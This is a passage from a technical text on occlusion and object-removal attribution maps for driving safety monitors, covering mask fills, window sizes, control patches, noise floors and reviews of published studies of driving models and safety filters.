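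*Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* describes sliding black or white patches over the image, but the maps it shows use only white ones. On a motorway, a white patch could look like the back of a van or glare from a low sun. The paper's maps come from a simulated car in an arena with obstacles, where the patch may resemble something quite different.

Grey, or the average colour of the frame, blends in better with asphalt and an overcast sky. *OASIC* (2026), a method for classifying partly hidden objects, paints uniform grey over whatever blocks the object to remove the obstruction's distracting appearance. But a grey square stands out against a dark hedge or a red lorry, and it may look like a concrete block or the back of a road sign.

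The effect of a flat colour also depends on the type of network. In *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion*, King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026) drew identical bars across the objects in 80 everyday photographs, using black, a colour from the object, or a colour from the scene. Classical convolutional networks, the family that includes ResNet, did worst with black bars, while most transformers did worst with scene colours. The 165 human participants also did worst with scene colours, although the differences were small. They matched 87.4 per cent of objects correctly with black bars and 85.5 per cent with scene-coloured bars, compared with 93.0 per cent with no bars.

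These are general classifiers, but Kuhn's camera monitor used ResNet50, so black squares might exaggerate the effects in its map. A monitor built on a transformer could be disrupted more by a patch in the colour of the road than by a black one, even though the road-coloured patch looks harmless to the engineer.

Blurring the masked area avoids hard colour contrasts and looks like fog or a raindrop on the lens, but it keeps colour and coarse shape. A blur wide enough to erase a pedestrian 15 pixels tall leaves a nearby car as a dark blob with two red smears, which the monitor may still treat as a braking car. The map then understates the importance of large objects compared with small ones. Random noise destroys shape more thoroughly but adds a texture that resembles heavy rain or the grain in a night-time camera image. The result also varies between random draws, so the developer has to average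 over several.

Picard and colleagues tested how well each fill removed information and how strange it made the image. They measured the first by how far the network's logits fell, and the second by the distance, in the network's internal features, to the nearest familiar image. Existing fills that removed more information also produced stranger images, and none did well on both measures. The researchers also gave the network images that consisted entirely of the fill. For most fills, the network still predicted some class with confidence, so a patch that looks empty to people can carry information for a network.

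A developer can run the same check on a driving monitor in a few seconds. If an all-black frame scores 0.9 and an all-grey one 0.2, black patches probably raise the score and hide part of an object's effect. The check is rough, since a small patch may act differently from a full frame.

Picard and colleagues also propose computing a fill for each network. They search for an image that brings the activations in the network's second-to-last layer to zero, so that the layer passes on no information. These images removed information more effectively than other fills that were equally strange, and they looked very different from one network to the next. But the method needs access to the network's internals, and a patch cut from such an image and pasted into a frame still has edges.

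### Synthesised backgrounds

Inpainting fills the window with content that a generative model predicts from the rest of the frame. It might replace the lead car with an empty lane, which looks natural but both removes the car and shows that the lane is clear. If the monitor treats a clear lane as a sign of safety, the score falls further than it would if the car's place were merely unknown. Inpainting gives the right comparison for a question such as "would this scene be critical without the car?"

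Inpainting can also put back the feature the developer wants to test. Picard and colleagues illustrate this with a known example, a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. When the developer hides the snow, the generative model draws new snow. If a driving monitor had learned to treat wet asphalt as critical, inpainting a patch of wet road would produce more wet road, and the map would be dark there even though the monitor relies on this shortcut.

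A related method fills the window many times and averages. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical survey, describes this as Prediction Difference Analysis:

$$S(u) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{b \sim p(x_u \mid x_{\setminus u})}\big[f(x_{u \leftarrow b})\big],$$

where $x_{\setminus u}$ is everything outside the window and $p$ gives the probability of each possible content of the window. The masked images stay close to real ones, but the developer needs a good model of $p$. The result also depends on how predictable the object is. Suppose the lead car stands in a queue, so that seven out of ten samples contain another car in its place. If the score is 0.82 with a car and 0.31 without, the average is 0.67 and the fall is only 0.15, compared with 0.51 for an empty lane. The car looks unimportant because the rest of the queue makes it likely.

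A simpler compromise is to remove the structure but keep the surrounding texture. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026) recommends this for networks that use ultrasound clips to estimate how much blood the heart pumps out. Its replacement preserves the local statistics of the image but contains no heart chamber. On a road, the equivalent would be a patch with the brightness and grain of the surrounding asphalt.

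### When the blocked view is the danger

A missing patch can be a reason for caution in a driving scene, whereas in general image classification it is mostly missing evidence. A driver who can't see one side of a junction should slow down, and a sound monitor might well raise its score when a large part of the frame goes black.

This counteracts the effect the map is meant to show. In the earlier example, hiding the pedestrian at the kerb lowered the score by only 0.08. Perhaps removing her lowered it by 0.20 and blocking the view of the kerb raised it by 0.12. An engineer who took 0.08 to be the pedestrian's whole effect would conclude that pedestrians barely affect the monitor's score. For the same reason, the map would have negative values along an empty lane, where hiding the road raises the score. Those values aren't necessarily errors, because a visibly clear lane is a good reason for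 a low score.

There is little evidence on how driving monitors respond to blocked views. In the closest study, *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation*, Cheng and Li (2026) tested general vision-language models on street photographs from the Cityscapes collection. They degraded each photograph with motion blur, low light or a randomly placed rectangular mask, at three strengths. The masks covered about 8, 15 and 25 per cent of the image. They asked the models whether it was safe to proceed and compared the answers with reference labels.

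In one published scene, cyclists and pedestrians are crossing in front of the car. An unnamed model of the GPT family answered "no" for the clean photograph and for the two smaller black masks. With the largest mask, it answered "uncertain" and cited the blocked view, although it still reported pedestrians and cyclists on the crossing. The largest mask therefore weakened the warning. If "no" counted as a criticality score of 1 and "uncertain" as 0.5, an occlusion map would show a fall of 0.5, which an engineer would probably attribute to hazards behind the mask. This result comes from only one scene.

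Across the photographs, the three models they measured moved in different directions. The table shows how often each gave a wrong safety answer.

| Model | Clean | 8% masked | 15% masked | 25% masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 58% | 46% | 42% | 32% |
| SigLIP | 80% | 84% | 88% | 88% |
| Qwen2-VL | 100% | 100% | 98% | 98% |

CLIP's improvement may come from greater caution, but the error rate doesn't show whether its answers moved towards "safe" or "unsafe". Cheng and Li take the improvement as a sign of unstable reasoning. The figures for Qwen2-VL are even harder to interpret, because Cheng and Li counted ambiguous replies as wrong. Only 4 per cent of its replies to clean photographs contained a usable yes or no, compared with 22 per cent under the largest mask. On this measure, the mask made the model more definite, the opposite of what happened in the printed scene.

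The masks were also far larger than the windows in most occlusion maps. In a frame of 640 by 360 pixels, a square covering 8 per cent of the area is 136 pixels wide, while a square window 40 pixels wide covers 0.7 per cent. A small patch probably won't trigger much caution if it covers part of a hedge, but it might if it covers the far end of the lane.

### Choosing the window size

An object $w$ metres wide and $d$ metres away appears about $Fw/d$ pixels wide, where $F$ is the focal length in pixels. For a frame 640 pixels wide and a horizontal field of view of 60 degrees, $F$ is about 554. A car 1.8 metres wide is then 50 pixels wide at 20 metres and 17 pixels wide at 60 metres. A pedestrian at 60 metres is about 5 pixels wide and 16 tall.

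A window of 10 pixels hides about a twentieth of the car at 20 metres. The rest of the car is enough to recognise it, so the map can be dark over an object that caused the alarm. At 60 metres, a window of 40 pixels covers more than the width of a lane and can merge neighbouring road users in the map. MathWorks' default mask, a fifth of the frame's width and height, would cover about 14 metres of road at that distance.

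No single mask size suits the whole frame. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), which studies networks that predict how authentic people find an image, masks squares 3, 17 and 65 pixels wide around every pixel. This took around two hours per image for 60 networks, or about two minutes per network. For driving, a developer could skip the smallest size and use a longer stride. The mask could also grow from the horizon towards the bottom of the frame, since nearer objects appear lower and larger. But larger masks hide more of the scene, so a fall in the network's output under a large mask isn't directly comparable with one under a small mask.

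The relevant size is the one at the monitor's input. If the monitor shrinks the frame to 224 by 224 pixels, the pedestrian at 60 metres is less than 2 pixels wide. A dark map over her may then mean that the monitor had too few pixels to detect her, which no choice of mask would change.

For a monitor that takes several frames, the mask also has a duration. The study of heart ultrasound hid the left ventricle either in the two frames that doctors had annotated or in the whole clip, and the two tests led to opposite conclusions about whether the network used the ventricle. The study concludes that both tests are valid but answer different questions. Hiding a braking car in just the last frame tests only whether the monitor needs to see the car in that frame, because the car is still visible in the earlier ones.

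### Squares, superpixels and outlines

Square masks can be placed without knowing what is in the scene, but they cut through objects and add straight edges that rarely match edges in the frame. Superpixels, which are groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours, follow the visible edges. A frame might have 50 or 100 of them, so the map needs fewer runs than it would with a fine grid of squares. Because the pixels are grouped by colour, a black car may be joined to its shadow and a red car may be split into bodywork and windows. Superpixels also differ in area, and a large one can have a large effect simply because it hides more.

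Masking an object along its outline gives the clearest link between a fall in the score and a thing on the road, and whole-object removal builds on this. But the method needs a source of outlines, and a program that finds only vehicles and people will never outline the crane. Filling the outline with a flat color also preserves the object's silhouette, so a black patch in the shape of a car still looks like a car. King and colleagues note that transformers tend to rely on shape and convolutional networks on texture, which suggests that the silhouette would matter more for transformers. Widening the mask by a few pixels and smoothing its edge removes some of the shape but also hides a little of the background.

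### Augmenting the masked images

Valois and colleagues tried to reduce the problem of unfamiliar images without changing the fill. Developers usually train classifiers on images that have been rotated, recoloured or otherwise augmented, so augmented images resemble those the network was trained on. For each mask, the method produces 32 augmented versions of the masked image and compares them with augmented versions of the full image. It records the network's feature vector for each version, just before the classification layer, and summarises each set of vectors by its main directions. The mask's value depends on the angles between the two sets of directions, so a region counts as important if hiding it changes the direction of the features.

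They compared this with an ordinary sliding window, using general classifiers and 50,000 everyday photographs. Their overall measure is the insertion score minus the deletion score, all divided by the "minimal size", which is the share of pixels needed to bring the features back close to their original values. This measure rose from 0.880 to 0.901. The whole gain came from the minimal size, which fell from 0.251 to 0.231, since insertion and deletion both became slightly worse (0.549 to 0.539 and 0.328 to 0.331).

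That average combines very different results across networks. For ResNet-50, the minimal size fell from 0.255 to 0.137, but for one transformer it barely changed and for the other it rose from 0.155 to 0.210. The two methods may also have been compared using masks of different sizes. The table's caption says the sizes were the same, but the text gives 64 pixels for the new method and 32 for the sliding window. The gain is too small and uneven to show that augmentation solves the problem.

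This method has two further drawbacks for a driving monitor. It still sets the hidden region to zero, so the developer still has to choose a fill. The angle between feature directions also has no sign, so the map has the same weakness as one made from absolute values.

Developers could also include masked frames in the monitor's training data so that such frames are no longer out of distribution. King and colleagues found that training a ResNet with bars in colours from the image made it more robust than training it with neutral bars. A monitor's masked training frames need careful labelling, because if a random patch hides the only hazard and the label stays "critical", the monitor learns to raise its score when no danger is visible, perhaps in response to the patch itself.

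### Repeating the map with control masks

Since no fill is neutral, the practical approach is to make maps with several fills and keep the regions that stand out in all of them. Black, grey, blur and inpainting fail in different ways, so the fill is unlikely to be the reason a region stands out under all four. With windows of 20, 40 and 80 pixels and a stride of half the window, four fills require 11,408 runs per frame. At 16.1 milliseconds per run, this takes about three minutes, plus the time for inpainting.

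The developer then needs to measure how much the mask itself changes the score. She places a control mask of the same size, shape and fill on empty road, at about the same height in the frame, and subtracts its effect from that of the tested region. One control isn't enough, because the effect varies from place to place. If she uses 19 controls, a region no different from them has only a one in twenty chance of lowering the score more than all of them. Empty road is itself a sign of safety, so some controls should lie on verges or walls.

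Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, apply the same idea to whole maps. They compare each map for a detector of AI-generated photographs with three controls made without the detector: random noise, a blob in the centre and the outlines in the image. A map passes only if deleting the regions it highlights changes the detector's score more than deleting those highlighted by the best control. In driving, the central blob would be hard to beat, since the car ahead is usually near the middle of the frame. Kuturin and colleagues caution that a successful map has passed only one test, with one kind of replacement.

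Suppose the falls in score in the earlier example came from a grey fill, and a grey control patch on empty road raised the score by 0.03. The corrected fall for the lead car is then 0.51 + 0.03 = 0.54. The table gives invented values for the other fills, each corrected with its own control patch.

| Region | Black | Grey | Blur | Inpainted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead car | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
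| Pedestrian at the kerb | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Road shadow | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

If the controls differ from each other by up to 0.05, the car and the pedestrian pass under every fill, and the developer can report both. The shadow passes under only two fills, so she shouldn't report it as a cause of the alarm. She shouldn't dismiss it either, because a black patch on the road looks much like a shadow, and inpainting may have redrawn the shadow. Filling the masked area with sunlit asphalt from the same frame would test the shadow's effect properly.

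## From a bright region to reliance on an object

In the last example, the lead car stood out under all four fills, so the engineer can report that this part of the frame raised the score, but not yet that the monitor relies on cars. The windows that covered the car also covered its shadow and a strip of the lane. The car was also near the middle of the frame, where lead cars nearly always appear, so the monitor might respond to anything dark in that position. And one frame can't show whether the monitor treats other cars the same way.

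To use the map to support a claim about cars, the researcher has to outline the objects, turn the map into one number per object, allow for each object's size, and repeat the measurement over many critical and safe scenes.

### One number per object

A simulator can supply exact outlines. For recordings, a person can draw them or a segmentation network can produce them. Detection boxes are cheaper, but a box around a cyclist also contains the road between his wheels and perhaps part of the car behind him. If $O$ is the set of pixels inside an outline and $|O|$ is their number, the developer can take either the sum or the mean of the map $M$:

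$$\text{sum}(O) = \sum_{p \in O} M(p), \qquad \text{mean}(O) = \frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{p \in O} M(p).$$

The choice can reverse the order of the objects, as in this invented frame of 640 by 360 pixels.

| Object | Area in pixels | Mean of the map | Sum of the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck in the next lane | 30,000 | 0.02 | 600 |
| Lead car | 2,000 | 0.25 | 500 |
| Pedestrian at the kerb | 600 | 0.10 | 60 |

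The truck's sum is ten times the pedestrian's, while its mean is a fifth as large. If a grey patch lowers the score by 0.02 wherever it is placed, the truck's entire sum comes from the grey fill. But the mean can understate reliance on a large object like the truck, because each window hides only a small part of it.

The overlap between windows adds to the sum's bias. In the earlier example, a distant pedestrian filled one cell, and the averaging spread her effect over nine. Their values add up to 1.6, of which only 0.4 lies inside her outline. The other three quarters count towards whatever surrounds her. A truck much wider than the window loses only a small share of its effect at its edges.

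Dividing the mean by the map's average over the whole frame allows comparisons between frames. A value of 1 means the object is as bright as the frame average. But dividing by area can overcorrect, because size in the image also indicates distance. A car at 10 metres covers about four times as many pixels as the same car at 20 metres, and a sound monitor should respond more strongly to the closer car. The control patches described earlier avoid this problem because they correct for the number of hidden pixels but keep the effect of the car being close.

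### Two ratios from 2018

Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks*, proposed an early formal version of this step for image classifiers and object detectors in automated driving. They start from an occlusion map that shows the probability of the original class that remains when a patch covers each location. A location is "hot" if this probability falls below a chosen threshold. Let $P_{\text{hot}}$ be the set of hot locations, and $P_{\text{occ}}$ the set of locations where the patch covers at least part of the object. The two metrics are

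$$\text{interpretation precision} = \frac{|P_{\text{hot}} \cap P_{\text{occ}}|}{|P_{\text{hot}}|}, \qquad \text{occlusion sensitivity covering} = \frac{|P_{\text{hot}} \cap P_{\text{occ}}|}{|P_{\text{occ}}|}.$$

In Cheng and colleagues' drawn example, a patch touches a human figure at 30 locations. Nine locations are hot, and five of those touch the figure, all at the head. The precision is 5/9, so almost half of the hot locations are in the surroundings. The covering value is 5/30, so hiding a small part of the figure matters at only a sixth of the possible locations. They consider a high covering value undesirable because many small obstructions could then cause the network to miss the object. In their photograph of a red car with people in front of it, the hot locations for the car were mostly on the car, while those for one of the people were often elsewhere. The photograph illustrates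 the calculation but doesn't show how common it is for hot locations to fall outside the object.

For a monitor, the natural threshold for hot locations is the verdict threshold. The hot locations in a critical frame are then exactly those where hiding the window flips the verdict to safe. But a monitor's verdict refers to the whole scene, not to a particular object as a detector's output does, so someone has to decide which objects are hazards before calculating the precision. Large hazards also raise the precision expected by chance. If a truck overlaps a third of all window positions, hot locations scattered at random would give a precision of about one third.

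### Removing the whole object

Object removal avoids the choice between sum and mean because it hides everything inside the outline at once. The effect of object $o$ is

$$D(o) = f(x) - f(x_{-o}),$$

where $x_{-o}$ is the frame without the object. A frame with 15 road users needs 15 runs, compared with 527 for the sliding window described earlier, although making the edited frames can take longer than running the monitor.

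With a flat fill, a mask that follows an object's outline leaves its silhouette visible, while a box also hides parts of neighbouring objects. In *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On*, Goldshmidt (2025) compared both masks with a compromise, a box that leaves neighbouring objects uncovered. He tested them on everyday photographs with GPT-4o and three other older general vision-language models. His program masks objects singly and in combinations, and records how much the model's answer to a question changes.

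With GPT-4o, the program ranked the object needed for the answer first in 57.6 per cent of cases with outlines, 53.2 per cent with boxes and 60.6 per cent with the compromise. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the figures were 59.6, 58.1 and 67.5 per cent. The plain boxes changed the answers most but identified the right object least often for these two models. A large fall in a monitor's score therefore does not prove that the mask was good, because the mask may have hidden two objects.

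Choosing the object nearest the centre of the photograph was right 37.5 per cent of the time. Like the central blob used to test whole maps, this method could do even better on road scenes, so a developer should check that her results beat it. Goldshmidt's figures also depend on GPT-4o, which he used to write the questions and choose the object needed to answer each one.

Inpainting leaves no flat silhouette, but the rest of the frame can still show that the object was there. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, had to discard edits in which a vehicle was gone but the red glare of its tail lights remained. They studied driving models that write a reason for the next manoeuvre and plan a path. They found the object mentioned in each reason, outlined it in every frame and camera view,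 and corrected the outlines by hand.

Five people then rated three removal programs on a scale from 1 to 5. ObjectClear averaged 4.67 for removing shadows, reflections and similar traces, while the other two averaged 3.44 and 3.21. ObjectClear can change pixels outside the object's outline, which probably explains most of its lead. A developer who uses it removes the car together with its shadow, so her result applies to the two together.

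Manalu and colleagues discarded any of ObjectClear's final edits that still showed the object or a trace of it, or that contained a large artefact. This makes the remaining tests cleaner, but it probably also favours isolated objects over cars in dense traffic, which are harder to remove.

In the frames that passed, the models' new reasons no longer mentioned the removed object, but the planned path did not always match the new reason. If a monitor also writes reasons, the developer should therefore measure the monitor's score as well as check whether the text has changed.

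Manalu and colleagues also ran each model with blank camera images as a scale for the other changes. This moved Alpamayo-1.5's planned path by an average of 3.28 metres. A developer can do the same with a monitor's score. If a blank frame lowers the score from 0.82 to 0.20 and removing the lead car lowers it to 0.31, removing the car has about four fifths of the effect of blanking the whole image. The scale is rough, since the monitor may react to the blank frame itself.

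### Removing road users from a stop-or-go model

The closest published work to this test on a driving monitor is *Who Make Drivers Stop?* (Li, Chan and Chen, 2020). Its network predicts from about one second of video whether a human driver will go or stop, where "stop" includes yielding and swerving around something. Like a monitor, the network produces a score and one of two answers, but it predicts the driver's behaviour rather than judging danger. The study used a Honda dataset of 104 hours of real driving.

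For each scene in which the driver stops, a detector finds the vehicles and pedestrians, and a tracker follows each one through the three input frames. The program removes each road user in turn from all three frames, reruns the network and records the score for "go". It then labels the road user whose removal gave the highest score as the cause of the stop.

The removal takes place inside the network. Partial convolution, a technique from inpainting, computes image features from the visible pixels only, so the developer does not have to choose a colour to fill the gap. The network also has a separate feature vector for each road user and averages these vectors before making its prediction, so the program leaves the removed road user's vector out of the average. Otherwise, information about that road user could still reach the output. Any monitor that combines an image with a list of detected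 objects needs both removals.

Li and colleagues compared the named road user in 630 test frames with the one human annotators had marked. They repeated the test in *DROID* (Li, Chan and Chen, 2021), a longer study with a redesigned network. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent. The attention methods pick out objects or regions by the weight the network gives them.

| Method | Crossing vehicle | Crossing pedestrian | Parked vehicle | Congestion |
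|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 15.1 | 7.1 | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| Attention to objects (2020) | 36.5 | 21.2 | 20.1 | 8.9 |
| Attention to pixels, then masking (2020) | 41.9 | 21.5 | 34.6 | 62.7 |
| Removal, one model per scene type (2020) | 43.0 | 27.0 | 39.8 | 81.0 |
| Removal, one model for all scenes (2021) | 32.5 | 12.9 | 28.4 | 57.5 |

Removal did best in all four kinds of scene in 2020, but its lead over masking the regions with high attention was only 1.1 points for crossing vehicles. The 2021 figures are more relevant to a monitor, which must handle every kind of scene. For pedestrians, they are not far above those for a random choice. Li and colleagues suggest that the network tended to select vehicles because its training data contained about 17 vehicles for each pedestrian.

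All these accuracies require the detected box to fit the annotated one closely. In 2020, when a 50 per cent overlap was enough, removal reached 49.2, 35.7, 47.1 and 92.9 per cent. More importantly, the accuracies measure agreement with human annotators, who marked the closest vehicle or pedestrian of the relevant kind. If the network stopped because of a different pedestrian, a test that correctly identified that pedestrian would still be marked wrong. An engineer inspecting a monitor wants to find such cases, so she shouldn't discard a result because it disagrees with her own view of the hazard.

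Li and colleagues' training method also affects how the network responds to missing objects. They removed random road users from "go" scenes and kept the label, reasoning that a driver who wasn't stopping would also have gone without them. In 2020, this raised the accuracy for parked vehicles from 24.7 to 39.8 per cent and for crossing pedestrians from 18.9 to 27.0 per cent. They couldn't do this for "stop" scenes because they didn't know which object had caused the stop. Without the car in front, for example, the driver might still have stopped for a red light.

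A monitor could be trained the same way, but with road users removed only from safe scenes. Holes would then appear only in images labeled "safe", and the monitor could learn to lower its score for any image with a hole. If it did, removing any object would lower the score, and the monitor would seem to rely on that object even if it didn't. Control patches on empty road would reveal this because they would lower the score too.

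One of Li and colleagues' examples shows that the removal method can change the score. In a scene with a group of pedestrians, removing any one of them gave a high score for "go", although the others were still in the way. Li and colleagues suspected that partial convolution also weakened the features of the people next to the gap. When they used inpainting instead, the scores were lower, as expected. They tested this on only one image, so the result doesn't show how often the problem occurs.

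### Planned paths with and without an object

Removal is cleaner when a driving model takes a list of objects as input, because deleting an entry leaves no hole. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, did this in more than 80,000 simulated scenes with PlanT 2.0, a planner that receives a road map, a route, the speed limit and a box for each object. They defined the relevance of object $o$ as

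$$R_o = \max\left(\frac{|v - v_{-o}|}{2.0\ \text{m/s}},\ \frac{\mathrm{ADE}_o}{1.5\ \text{m}}\right).$$

Here $v$ and $v_{-o}$ are the planned speeds with and without the object, and $\mathrm{ADE}_o$ is the average distance between corresponding points on the two planned paths. An object counts as relevant if $R_o$ is greater than 1.

The two denominators are noise floors. PlanT's output changes slightly when it receives the same objects in a different order, so Lusvarghi and Gozalvez measured these changes and used their 99th percentile as the denominators. The resulting test is strict enough that slowing the car by 1.5 m/s (more than 5 km/h) does not make an object count as relevant unless the object also shifts the path.

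They used this measure to check whether the planner's attention weights identify the objects that affect its plan. On straight roads with one lane in each direction, the weights identified the relevant object in 98.3 per cent of scenes that had one. In the other types of scene, when there were two relevant objects, the weights identified only about 48 per cent of them. The weights also tended to single out the car directly ahead, whether or not it affected the plan. At one junction, they singled out a car ahead that was already leaving and missed the one crossing the planned path.

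A camera monitor has no object order to shuffle, but a developer can still measure its noise floor by shifting the frame by a pixel, compressing it again or removing patches of empty road. The floor is the 99th percentile of the resulting changes in the score. A smaller change from hiding an object should not count as evidence that the monitor relies on it.

Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo (2026), in *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis*, compared planned paths in a different way. They started with an empty road and added one vehicle at a time, because two approaching cars can each look irrelevant when only one of them is removed. The planner was Autoware, an open-source driving system that plans five seconds ahead in steps of a tenth of a second. The relevance of vehicle $n$ is the average distance between the path planned on the empty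 road and the path planned with only that vehicle present:

$$\mathrm{ADE}_n = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left\lVert q_k^{\text{empty}} - q_k^{(n)} \right\rVert.$$

Here $q_k$ is the planned position at step $k$, and $K$ is the number of steps. The data came from 10,000 simulated scenes at one T-junction without traffic lights, pedestrians or cyclists.

In one scene, the ego vehicle was crossing the junction at 50 km/h when a car turning in from the left forced it to slow down. That car's relevance was 6.1 metres, but it was zero when the car stopped and gave way. An existing dataset labels such a waiting car as important because the annotators considered it a potential danger. A planner and a human rater can therefore disagree about the same car, and a monitor trained on human ratings may well respond to the waiting car.

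Lusvarghi and colleagues then trained a small model to predict relevance and used it to draw top-down heatmaps of the junction. When the ego vehicle went straight, the relevant vehicles were in the same places at 20 and 50 km/h, but their relevance was much larger at 50 km/h. Part of this increase comes from measuring relevance in metres. In five seconds, a car covers about 69 metres at 50 km/h and 28 metres at 20 km/h, so an unexpected stop displaces the faster car's planned path much further.

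The relevant vehicles were in lanes from which they could meet or cross the ego vehicle's planned path, so their locations for a left turn differed from those for a right turn or for driving straight on. In the published heatmaps, the ego vehicle also approaches from a different arm of the junction for each manoeuvre, so the maps don't isolate the effect of the manoeuvre.

All of these models drive or predict driving, so their results do not show which objects a monitor responds to. The same procedure can be used on a monitor, with the criticality score in place of the planned path. The advice to group scenes by speed and intended manoeuvre also applies. If an oncoming car raises the score only when the ego vehicle is turning left, an average over all scenes will make oncoming cars look nearly irrelevant. A monitor that receives only images may be unable to tell left turns from other manoeuvres,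 and similar effects in both groups would suggest that it is.

### From one car to cars in general

Results for a whole class of objects can be more stable than results for a single object. In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) used inpainting to remove 3,062 objects, one at a time, from 210 real street scenes. They measured how far each removal moved the average planned path of the driving model Alpamayo 1. Removing a bus moved this path by 0.66 metres on average, a traffic light by 0.48, a person by 0.46 and a car by 0.35.

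Cars had the largest effect in 37.1 per cent of the scenes, more than any other class. But cars made up about half of all the objects, and only 5.0 per cent of them ranked first in their scene, compared with 19.1 per cent of the buses. Much of the count for cars comes from how common they are, so the count alone doesn't show that the model responds mainly to them. Size also matters, since the objects that ranked first covered an average of 38,706 pixels and those that ranked second covered 13,932.

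Alpamayo 1 samples its paths at random, so Panda and colleagues ran it three times with different random seeds. Only 39.7 per cent of the objects in the top three stayed there. They conclude that patterns across classes are reliable but attribution to single objects is not. They did not apply a noise floor like the one used for PlanT, so many of the rankings probably reflect random variation. In one scene, the top-ranked object was a tennis racket. A monitor that always gives the same score for the same frame would avoid this problem, but its ranking could still change with the fill or a small shift of the mask.

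A class can also be too broad. Removing red traffic lights moved the path by 0.76 metres on average, and removing green ones moved it by 0.23 metres, although the program could identify the colour of only 119 of the 531 lights. For a monitor, a similar division might be between braking cars and cars moving at a steady speed.

Comparing critical scenes with safe ones can show whether the monitor responds to any car ahead or to something specific to the cars in critical scenes. Suppose an engineer removes the lead car from 100 critical and 100 safe frames, with the cars at similar distances and positions. She measures the fall in log-odds because the safe scores are already close to zero and have little room to fall. If the average fall is 2.1 in the critical frames and 0.2 in the safe ones, the monitor responds to something that distinguishes the cars in the critical frames, perhaps their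 brake lights. If it is 2.1 in both, any car ahead raises the score, and something else in the scene separates critical from safe.

To separate the effect of the car from the effect of its position, she can remove same-sized patches from the same place in frames where the lane is empty, and remove cars that are off to one side. The frames should come from many different drives, since 100 frames from the same traffic jam are close to a single observation.

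Suppose removing the lead car changes the verdict to safe in 71 of the 100 critical frames, and removing an equally large patch of road does so in 3. The engineer can report that the verdict depended on the lead car in 71 of these frames with this removal method. She would have to run the test on scenes with cyclists, cars at night or roads in another city before making the same claim about them.

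## What published maps of safety classifiers have shown

Researchers who publish heatmaps of driving safety models usually print a few maps and judge them by eye. They rarely give a count like the 71 frames out of 100 in the last example. Most of the maps come from gradients or attention weights, without hiding any part of the image. The closest published match to an occlusion map of a driving monitor is in *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, in which Ihab Tabbara, Yuxuan Yang and colleagues mapped several safety filters for a simulated car that drives in an arena, not on a road.

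### Occlusion maps of safety filters

A safety filter has to estimate whether the car can still avoid a collision. Let $h(s)$ be a safety margin that is negative when the car, in state $s$, is in a collision. The filter's value is

$$V(s) = \sup_{\pi} \inf_{t \ge 0} h\big(\xi_s^{\pi}(t)\big),$$

where $\xi_s^{\pi}(t)$ is the car's state at time $t$ if it starts from $s$ and follows policy $\pi$. For each policy, the formula takes the smallest margin during the whole drive, and the value is the best of these margins. If it is negative, the car will hit something whatever it does. A neural network learns an approximation of this value from simulated driving.

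The maps come from CarGoal, a task in which a car with a forward-facing camera has to reach a goal among hazards. Tabbara and colleagues trained the driving policy without a penalty for collisions, so only the safety filter can prevent them. Each filter uses a pretrained vision network, its backbone, to turn the image into features. The researchers either froze the backbone or fine-tuned it while training the filter.

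The researchers slid white patches over the image and coloured a location blue if hiding it raised the value, which corresponds to a fall in the criticality score. They left locations where the value fell uncoloured, so the maps don't show which parts of the image lowered the criticality score. When a cube was in front of the car, they judged that only two filters focused on it. One used DINO-CLS, the single summary vector that the vision network DINOv2 computes for an image, and the other used VC1, a network pretrained on robot footage and everyday images. The VC1 map was stronger on the top of the cube than on its front, although the researchers consider the front more important for safety.

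Tabbara and colleagues suggest that DINOv2 learned about depth because its pretraining data included depth-estimation datasets. This can't be the whole explanation, because another of their filters, DINO, uses the same network's features for each image patch, and they did not report that it focused on the cube.

One way to check the maps is to compare them with how well each filter prevented collisions. The table shows how many time steps per episode the car spent in a failure state, averaged over 50 episodes. Without a filter, the average was 61.06. In the "look-ahead" column, the filter predicts the next state and then evaluates it.

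| Backbone | Frozen | Frozen, look-ahead | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-CLS | 48.62 | 68.82 | 30.68 |
| VC1 | 53.48 | 77.36 | 19.40 |
| ResNet | 54.82 | 60.36 | 19.74 |
| DINO | 57.70 | 35.16 | 35.78 |
| R3M | 73.42 | 35.60 | 48.52 |

The paper does not specify whether the maps show frozen or fine-tuned filters. If the filters are frozen, DINO-CLS and VC1, the two credited with focusing on the cube, also had the fewest violations in the first column, which would support the maps. But they had the most violations among the look-ahead filters, which use the same kind of frozen value function. If the filters are fine-tuned, ResNet did better than DINO-CLS without being credited with focusing on the cube. The published results therefore can't show whether a filter that responds to the obstacle prevents more collisions.

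The violation counts are also an imperfect measure, because a filter can lower them by keeping the car from making progress. The car reached its goal in every episode without a filter, but in 20 to 32 per cent of episodes with the five fine-tuned filters in the table, and in none with R3M and look-ahead. Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning can make a filter too conservative.

A map and a filter's interventions may also differ because the paper defines the value as that of the best available action, while a filter without look-ahead intervenes based on the value of the action that the driving policy proposes. Suppose there is a cube ahead and free space to the left. Steering left has a value of 0.8 and driving straight on has a value of −0.2. With the cube hidden, both have a value of 0.9. A map of the best action's value shows a change of only 0.1 at the cube, although hiding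 it raises the value of driving straight on by 1.1 and could stop the filter from intervening. To explain an intervention, a developer should map the value of the proposed action.

The paper does not report the patch size or stride either, so another team could not reproduce the maps exactly or tell whether the patch was too small to reveal a response to the cube.

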